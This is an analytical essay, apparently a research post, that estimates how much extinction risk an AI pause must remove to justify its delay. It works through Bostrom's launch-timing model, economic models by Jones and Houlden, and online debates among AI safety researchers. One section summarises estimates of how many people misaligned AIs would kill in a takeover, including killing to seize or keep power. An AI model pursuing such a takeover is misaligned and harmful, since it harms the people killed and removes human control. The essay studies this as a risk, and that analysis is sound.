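People get that benefit only if they are alive when the technology arrives, so someone with a person-affecting view has to balance the risk that people die in a catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age while waiting. Bostrom doesn't say where the balance lies, but we can estimate it roughly from death rates.

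### A threshold from the death rate

Suppose that a successful launch of advanced AI soon ends most deaths, and that a catastrophe kills everyone. The break-even formula then applies to the average share of today's population that survives, with the yearly death rate as λ. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, which Our World in Data keeps up to date, count 63 million deaths in 2025 in a population of around 8.2 billion. That makes λ about 0.77%. At a 20% risk, a one-year pause must remove at least

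0.8 × 0.77% = 0.61 percentage points

of extinction risk. Removing one point justifies about 20 months of delay. The threshold is nearly 40 million times the one for lost galaxies, and almost eight times the one for a background risk of 0.1% a year. Other catastrophes would kill living people too, so adding that background risk raises the threshold to about 0.7 points.

The word "soon" in the first assumption matters less than it seems. If cures took ten years to follow a launch, a one-year pause would still delay them by one year, and about one year's worth of people would miss them because of the pause. The threshold depends more on how many deaths AI would prevent. If AI prevented only half, and each death counted equally, the threshold would fall to 0.3 points.

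The formula also gives equal weight to a death that AI could have prevented and a death that AI causes. Many people would call the first a missed benefit and the second a harm. Barnett, who comments online as MatthewJBar, rejects this distinction, arguing that someone who blocks a cure for cancer harms the patient who then dies of it. A critic replied that this example assumes the cure poses no serious danger to anyone else, which is the point in dispute about AI. If deaths caused by AI were given twice the weight of deaths from waiting, a one-year pause would need to remove only a little over 0.2 points of existential risk to be worth the delay.

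### How much longer people would have to live

A count of deaths leaves out how many years of life each person loses. Suppose that AI medicine would give only ten more years to each person who would otherwise die during a one-year pause. With an 80% chance of a successful launch, those people would lose about 500 million years of life in expectation because of the pause. But the pause would also postpone the 20% chance that everyone dies. Adding a year for 8.2 billion people with 20% probability gives about 1.6 billion years of life in expectation. The pause would therefore be good for people now alive even if it removed no risk.

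A pause loses more years of life than it gains by postponing the danger if AI would give the people who die during the pause more than about 33 extra years each. If AI would give everyone a thousand years, those people would lose around 50 billion years of life in total, the benefit of postponing the danger would hardly matter, and the threshold would return to about 0.6 points. The person-affecting case for speed therefore depends on AI greatly extending life, not just improving treatment for a few diseases.

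This extension doesn't have to be likely. A 1% chance of living another 10,000 years amounts to 100 extra years on average, which gives a threshold of about 0.3 points. As the possible lifespan grows, the threshold again approaches 0.6, because nearly all the value that a catastrophe or a delay could destroy then depends on that 1% chance. A sceptic about life extension can avoid this conclusion by holding that each extra year is worth less than the one before. Bostrom grants that wealth has diminishing returns today, since Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means, but he sees no reason why the same must be true of longer health and greater mental powers.

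### Barnett and Nanda on a ten-year pause

In a 2025 online exchange with Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, Barnett applied this kind of calculation to a specific pause. Nanda had argued three years earlier, in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*, that people don't need a philosophy of future generations to take AI risk seriously. He thought a 1% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe in their lifetime, together with a 0.1% chance that biotechnology does, should be enough.

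Barnett assumed a 2% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe and, optimistically, that a ten-year pause would halve it. Annual deaths are likely to rise from 63 million to about 74 million by 2035, so Barnett used an average of 68 million. If AI could have saved all of these people, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of humanity, but lower everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe by only one percentage point. Barnett added that even a two-year pause that halved the risk would be expected to lose more lives than it saved, since over 1.5% of humanity would die in the meantime.

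The formula supports Barnett's conclusion. If the starting risk is 2%, a ten-year pause would have to remove almost nine percentage points, which is impossible. Even a pause that eliminated the risk would not be worth the delay if it lasted longer than about two and a half years. But the result depends heavily on the starting risk. In the running example, where the risk starts at 20%, a ten-year pause has to remove about seven points, so one that halved the risk would be worth the delay.

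Nanda agreed that if future lives have no value, a pause that lowers the risk by less than about one percentage point a year ("1% per year") is bad on utilitarian grounds. This threshold is the death rate rounded up. It is slightly too strict because it leaves out the factor 1 − p, where p is the risk. The correct threshold is about 0.75 points a year at a 2% risk and 0.61 at 20%.

The two still disagreed about how much risk a pause would remove. Nanda expected it to remove notably more than one percentage point a year, but thought a true pause almost impossible to achieve. Barnett's example removes a tenth of a point a year. The size of the risk alone can't settle whether a pause is worth the delay. A year of research that could cut the risk from 10% to 8% would easily justify a year's delay, although Barnett has suggested elsewhere that people who put the risk of extinction below about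 15% have a pragmatic reason to favour acceleration.

Nanda also said that human extinction would be bad beyond the deaths involved. Barnett doubted that most people care much about this, and offered a choice between two futures. In one, everyone now alive gets a hundred years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens take over the world. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, after which a new set of humans replaces them. Barnett expects most people to prefer the first, although it ends the human species. They probably would, but because the choice is also between a century of happiness and two years of misery, their preference would show only that the survival of the species doesn't outweigh everything else. They could still care about it quite a lot.

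### Does the rule lead to extinction?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, criticized the 1% rule in the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay that urges people to state their fears about AI openly. Habryka argued that anyone who followed the rule consistently would accept at least a 1% chance of extinction every year in exchange for faster AI, which would make humanity more likely than not to die out within a century. At 1% a year, the chance of surviving for 100 years is about 37%.

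But the rule doesn't require a new gamble each year. One commenter replied that someone who wants as many living people as possible to survive for a thousand years shouldn't keep taking risks that will probably kill everyone. Launching superintelligence is a single gamble, and if it succeeds, few choices of this kind remain. The rule also becomes stricter afterwards. If AI had cut the death rate by 99%, delaying another dangerous technology by a year would need to remove only about 0.006 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile. And if AI brought new risks every year without reducing deaths, the rule would give no reason to accept them.

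Habryka's other point, that the rule can recommend one very large gamble, is harder to answer. If the risk were 50% and fell by only 0.3 points a year, below the threshold of 0.38 points, a person-affecting planner would launch at once with an even chance of killing everyone. Habryka accepted that this follows if future people don't count. If AGI were 50 years away, most people now alive would die before it arrived, so rushing would make sense for them at any extinction risk below about 50%.

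Habryka posted a table made by ChatGPT in which 8% of people now alive die within ten years, 25% within 20 and 49% within 30. The later figures look far too high. If 49% died within 30 years, that would be about four billion deaths, an average of over 130 million a year and more than twice today's number. Ritchie and Mathieu report that births will stay near 135 million a year for two decades, and that deaths will rise only gradually towards the number of births. If deaths keep growing at the rate Barnett assumed, about 2.4 billion people will die in 30 years, equal to roughly 30% of today's population. Some of them haven't been born yet, so the share of people now alive who die would be lower.

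This correction matters for long pauses. If the risk starts at 50%, a 30-year pause would have to remove 48 percentage points of risk on the ChatGPT figures, but only about 21 if 30% of people die during the pause.

The commenter who defended the rule also doubted that such a long wait is the only way to bring the risk below 50%. Someone replying in the same thread argued that delaying vastly superhuman AI by about ten years would probably make sense even for a person who follows the rule. They put the chance that society will do as much about AI risk as the rule demands at only about 7%. Habryka thinks it unreasonable to ignore future people, but guessed that the current rush towards AGI would be a mistake even if we did ignore them, though the case for slowing down would be much weaker.

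### Young and old

The 0.61-point threshold is an average over everyone alive, but death rates vary widely with age. A person who cares only about their own survival would replace λ with their own chance of dying. If the existential risk is 20%, an older person with a 5% chance of dying each year would need a one-year pause to reduce it by at least four percentage points, while most young adults would need only a small fraction of a point.

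Nanda, then in the mid-twenties, told Barnett that slowing AI down was well worth it from a purely selfish perspective. Barnett replied that, by 2019 actuarial figures, a 25-year-old American man had a 4.3% chance of dying before 45. Nanda later asked an AI research tool for a personal estimate, which was 1.5% to 3% over 20 years. Only 0.5 to 1 percentage point of this came from chronic illness, where better medicine would help most. The rest was mainly accidents and suicide, which AI might prevent less reliably.

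These figures lead to different answers about whether a pause is worthwhile in a case Nanda described, where a 20-year pause lowers the chance that AI kills everyone from 2% to 1%. If AI would have prevented all the deaths in Barnett's figure, the pause would need to remove 4.4 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile for a selfish 25-year-old. If AI would have prevented only the deaths from chronic illness, the threshold would be between half a point and one point, and the pause would be just about worthwhile. Barnett also asked whether Nanda had older relatives to care about, and including them would raise the threshold again.

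A government that counts every life equally would use the population average. That is reasonable if AI would give everyone the same very long life, because someone who dies at 80 would then lose almost as much as someone who dies at 20. If AI would add only a few decades, or if it is worse to die young than to die old, the average overstates the harm of a pause, because most of the people who die during a pause are old, while an AI catastrophe would kill people of all ages.

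### Children born during a pause

The person-affecting view as defined here ignores children born after the decision to pause. Bostrom's 2003 version is broader and includes people who will come to exist. The difference is large, because 132 million babies were born in 2025, more than twice the number of people who died that year.

In the thread with Habryka, another commenter distinguished preventing someone's birth from killing someone after they are born. Many people would see only the second as a wrong to that person. On their view, a pause that ends in catastrophe is worse than an immediate catastrophe, because it also kills the children born in the meantime. Counting those deaths raises the threshold for a one-year pause at a 20% risk from 0.6 to 0.9 points, and for a ten-year pause from about seven points to nine.

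The answer changes again if it is also a loss when a catastrophe stops those children from being born. An immediate launch that goes wrong then costs their lives as well, and the one-year threshold returns to about 0.6 points. (It would be a mistake to count the newborns only if there is a pause. World population grows by about 0.84% a year, so a pause would then seem worthwhile merely because more people would be around to benefit when it ended. But those children would also be born after a successful early launch.)

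### If a takeover leaves survivors

So far, the calculation has assumed that an AI catastrophe kills everyone. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of all living people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. The reasoning is that keeping humans alive would probably slow the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a slight preference for human survival might be enough for them to spare people. The AIs might still kill many people to seize or keep power.

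Others expect many more deaths. One reader of the notes thought there was at most a 10% to 15% chance that AIs would care about humans even a little. John Clark Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because he thinks humans would fight back rather than let industry displace them. His estimates imply that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. None of these figures is based on data, and Redwood Research calls its notes low-effort and very speculative.

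If the survivors went on to enjoy the same long lives as people would after a successful launch, these estimates would change the threshold a great deal. With p as a 20% chance of a takeover, a one-year pause would have to reduce that chance by:

| Average share of living people killed in a takeover | Threshold for a one-year pause |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2.9 points |
| 50% | 1.4 points |
| 89% | 0.7 points |
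| 100% | 0.6 points |

For someone who counts only the deaths of people alive today, the threshold could change fourfold depending on whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of them. Redwood Research thinks this difference shouldn't matter much for most people's decisions, since humanity would lose control of the future either way. That is true for someone who cares mainly about the far future.

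However, survivors of a takeover might get none of the benefits and live out ordinary lifespans under AI rule, perhaps in shelters on a ruined planet. If a successful launch would have given them a thousand years of life, they would lose nearly as much as the dead, and the threshold would stay close to 0.6 points however many people survived.

### Medicine without more powerful AI

Deaths during a pause count against it only if more powerful AI would have prevented them and nothing else will. Nanda suggested that some policies are probably better than a complete pause because they would gain much of the safety while allowing far more biotechnology research. One reply to Habryka proposed using AI systems no more capable than top human experts, under tight control, to reduce deaths during the delay. If such systems prevented a quarter of deaths, the one-year threshold would fall from 0.61 to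 0.46 points.

Another commenter in that thread asked why society shouldn't fund research on ageing directly. The commenter estimated that around $200 billion a year goes to AI and far less than $10 billion to longevity research, and thought that moving the AI money to longevity research would do at least as much to extend life, with almost no risk of extinction. Habryka disagreed, arguing that humanity isn't very good at turning money into medical progress on demand, and expected investment in AGI to extend life much more.

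Even slow medical progress could change the choice if it would eventually end ageing by itself. At Barnett's death rates, about 18% of today's population would die in the next 20 years, and about 30% in the next 30. If ordinary medicine could stop ageing within 20 years, waiting for it would result in slightly fewer deaths than launching AI now at a 20% risk of extinction. If it took 30 years, launching now would result in fewer deaths unless the risk was above 30%.

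## Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence

In the February 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the person-affecting view to look for the launch date that would give existing people the longest and best lives. His basic model justifies much less delay than the death-rate threshold does. If the risk is 20%, another year of waiting has to remove almost two percentage points of it to be worthwhile.

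Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, although his 2003 argument for patience depended on them. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He had planned a second analysis from the impersonal view, but he says in a note on the online version that he postponed it because the paper was already so long, and that he may never do it. He adds that the best date all things considered also depends on other important factors.

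Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. Someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, but everyone now alive will die even if superintelligence is never launched, most of them within decades. A heart patient might sensibly wait for a better surgeon, but could die while waiting.

### Launching now or never

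The simplest version of the model allows only two choices, launching immediately or never. Without superintelligence, Bostrom gives people now alive an average of 40 more years, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He supposes that a successful launch would hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. The average person would then live for another 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

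(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any extinction risk below about 97%.

The risk limit depends on how long people would live after surviving a launch. If they lived another 60 years instead of 1,400, a launch would raise life expectancy only at risks below 33%. If those years were also twice as good, it would raise quality-adjusted life expectancy at risks below 67%.

The 97% figure is also easy to misread because it compares launching only with never launching, which is a weak alternative. At a 95% risk, launching immediately gives people an average of 70 more years of life, compared with 40 if superintelligence is never launched. But if research reduced that risk by a tenth each year, waiting about 15 years would raise the average to almost 790.

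### Choosing a date

To find the best date, Bostrom assumes that everyone faces the same constant yearly chance of dying, m0 = 1/40 before a launch and m1 = 1/1400 after a successful one. The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at p0 and falls steadily with safety research, so that after t years it is

p(t) = p0 · e^(−rt)

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105. The expected number of further years of life, if the launch comes after t years, is

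E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−rt))/m1

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. E(t) is highest at

t* = (1/r) · ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once.

With risk falling 10% a year, the best wait is about 0.7 years from a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years from 50%. In both cases the launch comes when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. The starting risk affects only how long it takes to get there. Bostrom calculates the best wait for many combinations, including these:

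| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% risk at start | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(His own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. That looks like a copying error, since his formula gives 31.4.)

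An early launch is usually best when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because most of the work is soon finished. The best launch date is latest when the starting risk is very high and research is slow but still useful.

Assuming a lifespan longer than 1,400 years, a figure that may seem arbitrary, would not make an immediate launch best in nearly every case, contrary to what some readers suspected. If a successful launch made people live for a million years, the best wait at an initial risk of 50% would fall only from 9.4 years to 9.1. Once the benefit is very large, the best wait depends mostly on the chance of living to receive it, which a longer lifespan doesn't change.

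### How much risk a year of waiting must remove

We can turn the model into an exchange rate by asking when E(t) is still rising. Another year of waiting increases life expectancy as long as the risk falls in that year by more than

m0(1 − p) − m1

This is nearly the same yearly test as in the basic break-even formula, with m0 in place of λ. People who die during the year lose the chance of a successful launch, which gives the term m0(1 − p). Waiting also gives people a year of ordinary life, worth 1/1400 of what a successful launch would give them, so the formula subtracts m1.

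At a 20% risk, the required fall is 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or about 1.9 percentage points. One point therefore justifies about six months of delay. At other levels of risk, the model gives these rates:

| Current risk | Fall in risk needed to justify another year | Delay that one point justifies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 points | 5 months |
| 20% | 1.9 points | 6 months |
| 50% | 1.2 points | 10 months |
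| 80% | 0.4 points | 2.3 years |
| 95% | 0.05 points | 19 years |

The required reduction in risk reaches zero when the initial risk is 97%, the same threshold as in the choice between launching now and never launching. Above that level, people would live longer on average if they waited, even if research did not reduce the risk.

### Why this rate is three times the death-rate threshold

The required fall of 1.9 points is about three times the 0.61 points calculated from the actual number of deaths each year. Almost all the difference comes from Bostrom's assumption that the yearly chance of dying is constant.

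A constant 1/40 chance of dying each year means that 2.5% of people die annually, or about 205 million of the present population. But Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, which is 62 million a year. Both figures are compatible with an average of 40 remaining years, but the constant rate makes many of the deaths happen too early, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die much later. In the model, 22% of people die within ten years, compared with about 8% on actuarial figures.

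This doesn't affect the 97% limit, which depends only on average lifespans. It matters a great deal for a pause of a few years, where the result depends on how many people die before the pause ends. Replacing 2.5% with the actual death rate of 0.77% lowers the required reduction at a 20% risk to 0.54 points. If risk starts at 20% and falls 10% a year, the best wait grows from eight months to about 11 years. This is a slight overestimate, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. At a death rate of 1%, the best wait would be just under nine years.

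So when safety research is steady, the short waits in the basic model depend heavily on an unrealistic pattern of deaths. Some of the model's other results still hold with a more realistic pattern. For example, an immediate launch would still be best if the risk started at 5% and fell by 10% a year.

### Discounting and better lives

Bostrom next supposes that people care less about years of life that are further away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 immediate years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. A successful launch then offers people less than twice what they already have, instead of 35 times as much, so the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97% to 44%.

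Discounting makes delay easier to justify in this model, although it made delay harder to justify when the benefit was a much better far future. The benefit of launching, as modeled so far, is extra years at the end of life, and people who discount the future heavily care little about those. If AI would also improve life soon after launch, discounting favors launching sooner.

Let ρ be the discount rate, and let life after a successful launch be k times as good as life today. The fall in risk needed to justify another year is then

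(m0 + ρ)(1 − p) − (m1 + ρ)/k

At a 20% risk and a 3% discount rate, the required fall in risk is 1.3 points if life gets longer but no better, and 2.9 points if it also becomes twice as good. Discounting starts to favour an earlier launch once life after the launch would be more than 25% better than now. The required fall would never exceed 4.4 points, however good life became, because rushing still lowers the chance of reaching that life.

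### Risk aversion

In the basic model, 1,400 years of life are 35 times as good as 40. Most people wouldn't accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, which suggests they value each extra year somewhat less than the one before. Bostrom models this by raising the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, a typical value in health economics. Doubling that total then makes a life about 1.7 times as good.

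The table shows how each change affects the best wait when risk falls by 10% a year:

| What the model includes | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| A 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| A 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, with risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

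These changes affect the best wait less than the pattern of deaths does. If the risk starts at 20%, each change shifts the wait by at most about three years, while using actual death rates adds eight to ten.

### Priority for the worst-off

Many people think governments should give extra weight to benefits for those who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, though he doesn't calculate by how much. People who are poor, sick or miserable have less to lose if a launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. The old and the sick are also less able to wait for a safer launch. Poor countries have younger populations than rich ones, but he reports that their people still have fewer years left to live on average.

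The argument can also favor launching later. If 70 years make a full life and further years add little, young people are worse off than the old because they may never reach 70, and an early launch puts their years before 70 at risk. Bostrom says this view would make the best wait significantly longer, but he rejects it. He thinks extra years seem unappealing at 80 mainly because they usually bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, many old people value their remaining time highly. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

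People also care about their families. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom expects these effects to roughly cancel out.

### A short pause once the system exists

The model so far assumes that superintelligence is ready to launch and that research proceeds at a steady speed. A more detailed version has two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a system they could deploy as AGI, and phase 2 is any deliberate pause between that point and deployment.

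Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive at the start of phase 2, when researchers have the real system to study and can also use its abilities to speed up their own work. In one of his scenarios, which begins with the system already available, a 20% risk would fall like this:

| Time since the system became available | Share of remaining risk removed, yearly rate | Risk at the end | Average fall per year |
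|---|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% | 20 points |
| Next year | 25% | 10.5% | 3.5 points |
| Next five years | 5% | 8.1% | 0.5 points |
| Later | 2% | – | Under 0.2 points |

When Bostrom includes discounting, better lives and risk aversion, he finds that the best pause in this scenario is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%. He assumes that research slows down at exactly these points, so the results largely reflect that assumption.

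This makes the result for a 20% risk fairly robust. After 1.3 years, the yearly fall in risk drops from about three points to about half a point, and any threshold between those two figures gives the same best pause. The threshold based on actual death rates is in that range, so the correction that lengthened the best wait from months to years in the basic model changes nothing here. It would matter if research slowed less sharply. If researchers could still remove 10% of the remaining risk each year after the first 1.3 years, they would at first remove 1.1 points a year, which is too little to justify waiting at Bostrom's death rate but enough at the actual one. If we count only years of life, the best pause would then last several years.

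The case for moving quickly through phase 1 is weaker. Suppose AGI is ten years away, the initial risk is 50%, and research before the system exists removes only 5% of the remaining risk a year. If the planner could have AGI immediately, the better choice under Bostrom's model would be to take it and then pause for 1.3 years before launch. The risk at launch would be 26%, compared with about 16% after ten years of preparation and the same pause.

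At Bostrom's death rate, only 78% of people survive a ten-year delay, so 66% of today's population can expect to benefit from a successful launch after the delay, compared with 74% without it. On actuarial figures, about 92% survive and the share after the delay rises to 77%, so waiting is better if we count only years of life. A planner who also discounts the future and expects life to become twice as good might still prefer to launch sooner.

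If researchers can learn how dangerous a system is, adjusting the launch date as they learn is better than fixing it in advance. Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, one for each 20% reduction in the remaining risk. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence of safety, but repeated failures are a strong warning. On average across the possible starting risks, testing in the scenario above lengthens the pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by two years because systems that keep passing can launch sooner. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

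Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then be ready to slow down before deploying it fully.

### Criticism of leaving out the future

Häggström accuses Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey defence, in which he would argue for the bold claim that humanity should hurry towards superintelligence but retreat, when challenged, to the modest claim that he merely worked out what follows from counting only existing people. Häggström holds him responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first, when misaligned AI might destroy everything before he gets to an analysis from an impersonal perspective.

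Commenters on LessWrong made a similar complaint. One pointed out that the paper presents surgery as the appropriate analogy without adding that this holds only on a person-affecting view. Bostrom replied that the title already mentions existing people, and that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible morality, and that philosophers can make progress by studying one part at a time. Bostrom also writes in the paper that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

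The critics are right that the model's conclusions are very sensitive to its choice of moral view, though studying one view at a time is normal in philosophy, and Bostrom's 2003 paper did so for the opposite view. One commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the basic model, with risk starting at 20% and falling by 10% a year, that sacrifice would allow a wait of almost 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to 6.4%. Even a three-year wait would remove four more percentage points of risk than the eight-month wait, while lowering life expectancy by less than 1%. A planner who cares even moderately about future generations would wait much longer than the model's best date.

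### Preferences and consent

Häggström also objects that the model measures people's wellbeing and ignores most of what they want. Many people want humanity to continue, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom agreed online that people have preferences about the world not ending, but thought they belonged in a separate analysis. That is hard to reconcile with the model's focus on existing people, since they are the ones who hold these preferences. If the model included them, extinction would be worse than the sum of the deaths, and the best launch date would be later.

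Häggström argues that even if Bostrom's calculation were right, nobody would be entitled to act on it without permission. He thinks developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, though not of everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. The surgery analogy makes the omission of consent stand out, because surgeons normally need the patient's consent.

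Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom lets the risk stand for the expected share of people who die. In the basic model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. A commenter argued that almost everyone would find the certain killing horrific, and that the 97% chance of extinction is even worse for anyone who cares about later generations, because it probably leaves no survivors.

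Bostrom replied that he did not mean to show that a 97% risk was acceptable, only that a launch would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level. He added that killing people selected by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives. His point about the 97% figure is fair, but the objection also applies to the timing model. In that model, launching at an 18.6% risk is equivalent to killing about 1.5 billion people so that everyone else can live much longer.

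### Missing alternatives and worse outcomes

Several commenters thought Bostrom gave too little attention to other ways of extending life. He does consider what would happen if a medical breakthrough lowered the death rate to its post-launch level before the launch. In that case, with AGI already available, a 20% starting risk and a 1.5% discount rate, the best pause is about five years. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so his main results effectively assume it won't happen.

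Others mentioned cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. If it worked, people who died during a pause might still benefit from a successful launch. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would justify a longer wait, but noted that very few people have signed up for cryonics and that anti-ageing research has been slow.

The model also assumes that death is the worst result of a failed launch. Some readers feared that AI could instead leave people in permanent servitude, perhaps under a small group that controlled it. If a failure were as bad for everyone as 1,400 good years would be good, then at a 20% risk, another year of delay would be justified if it cut the risk by 0.7 percentage points, rather than 1.9.

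A planner who reran the model every year would still launch eventually, because safety research lowers the risk in the meantime and so shortens the remaining wait. If risk falls by 10% a year, the planner launches when it reaches 18.6%, however often they repeat the calculation. One commenter had mistakenly worried that the planner would find each time that they should wait a few more years, and so would never launch.

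### Jones on growth and extinction

If the main benefit of AI were wealth instead of longer life, people should accept much less risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) considers an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year society uses it, but carries an illustrative 1% chance of extinction in each of those years. Society chooses how many years to run the AI before switching it off for good.

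Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly extinction risk, and v the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

δv < g

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. A 1% yearly risk is then as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gained. If the yearly risk were 2%, the loss would be 12%, which is more than the gain, and society should never switch the AI on.

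As people get richer, extra spending adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. So v rises, and at a 1% risk society should stop when it reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value:

| γ | Consumption when society stops | Years of use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
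| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

When γ is 1, doubling consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing however rich people already are, so large risks can be worth taking. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has a ceiling, and Americans are already close to it. If their present wellbeing is 6 on Jones's scale, the ceiling is 7 when γ is 2, and even infinite wealth would justify an extinction risk of at most one in seven, or 14%. When γ is 3, the limit is about 8%.

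Jones makes an important exception for AI that reduces deaths. Longer life and extinction are both measured in years lived, so the benefit doesn't shrink as people get richer, and large risks can be worth taking even when γ is high. This explains most of the contrast with Bostrom, whose model is mainly about longer life. Bostrom allows for risk aversion, but in his model extra years lose value only slowly, and their total value has no upper limit. The view that 70 years make a full life would set a limit, which would affect his model roughly as a high γ affects Jones's.

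Jones doesn't consider pausing to make the AI safer. Tom Houlden's extension of Jones's work, *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), adds that option and assumes the economy grows by 2% a year without AI. This growth weakens the case for taking risks, since people will get richer anyway. In one scenario, it cuts the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15.

Houlden then tests a six-month pause that lowers the AI's yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI-driven growth of 30% a year. The pause is worthwhile only if extra consumption loses value slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In the best case the pause raises the value of the future by about 3.3%, while in some others it lowers that value by around 0.4%. Houlden also calculated the best length of pause, but in August 2025 reported an error in the code behind those results. The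 corrected version shows that pausing is worthwhile in some cases.

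## Rates that weigh present lives and the far future together

At a 20% risk, a one-year pause must remove 0.000000016 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile if delay only means losing distant galaxies, and 0.61 points if it means people die while waiting. Most people care about both the living and the far future, so the rate they would accept is probably between the two.

Several people stated rates of this kind in May 2025, in the online discussion of *Winning the power to lose* (Grace, 2025). Grace argues that people who want to speed up or slow down AI mostly hope for the same outcome and disagree about the facts. She compares a win for those who want speed to a dog escaping onto a road, which is good for the dog only if the road is safe. Barnett replied that the two sides often disagree about values too, such as how bad it would be to delay medicine that could save people's ageing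 parents.

### The stated rates

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that, all things considered, a pause must remove 0.1 percentage points of existential risk per year of delay to be worthwhile. If deaths were the only downside of waiting, the rate would fall to 0.002 points. About 0.7% of the population dies each year, which is about 350 times this second rate.

Most of the 0.1 points therefore reflects what might go wrong during the delay, not deaths. Greenblatt put the chance of a shock that leaves worse actors in control of AI at around 1% a year, assuming the United States already takes strong action against misaligned AI. If such a shock raised the risk from AI by ten points, for example, each year of waiting would add 0.1 points.

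Habryka objected that 0.1 points was far too high, but withdrew the objection once Greenblatt explained that the figure was not a simple trade of extinction risk against a year of benefits. Habryka had argued that no government would knowingly accept a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AGI a year sooner, and that society would probably endorse a level nearer 0.01%. Greenblatt's figure for that simple trade is 0.002 points, a fifth of Habryka's guess about society.

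In another discussion, a supporter of pausing AI accepted a similar risk, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models. Someone replied that this amounts to 800,000 expected deaths among people now alive. The supporter would have accepted more risk given a concrete plan to use AI against pandemics and other dangers.

Greenblatt and Barnett disagreed more deeply about the ordinary person's rate, which Greenblatt put nearer 0.1 points than 1 and Barnett put nearer 1. Another participant, Logan Riggs, started from the "1% per year" rule but noted that parents who care mostly about their young children should accept a year's delay for 0.1 points, or perhaps even 0.02, because children rarely die.

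Each rate implies a judgement about how bad extinction is. If extinction is exactly as bad as the deaths it involves, a year's delay must remove at least 0.61 points of risk to be worthwhile. Anyone who would wait a year for a smaller reduction must think extinction is worse than that, and dividing 0.61 by their rate shows how many times as bad they consider it.

| Rate | Cut in risk per year of delay | Delay that one point justifies | Badness of extinction, as a multiple of everyone's deaths |
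|---|---|---|---|
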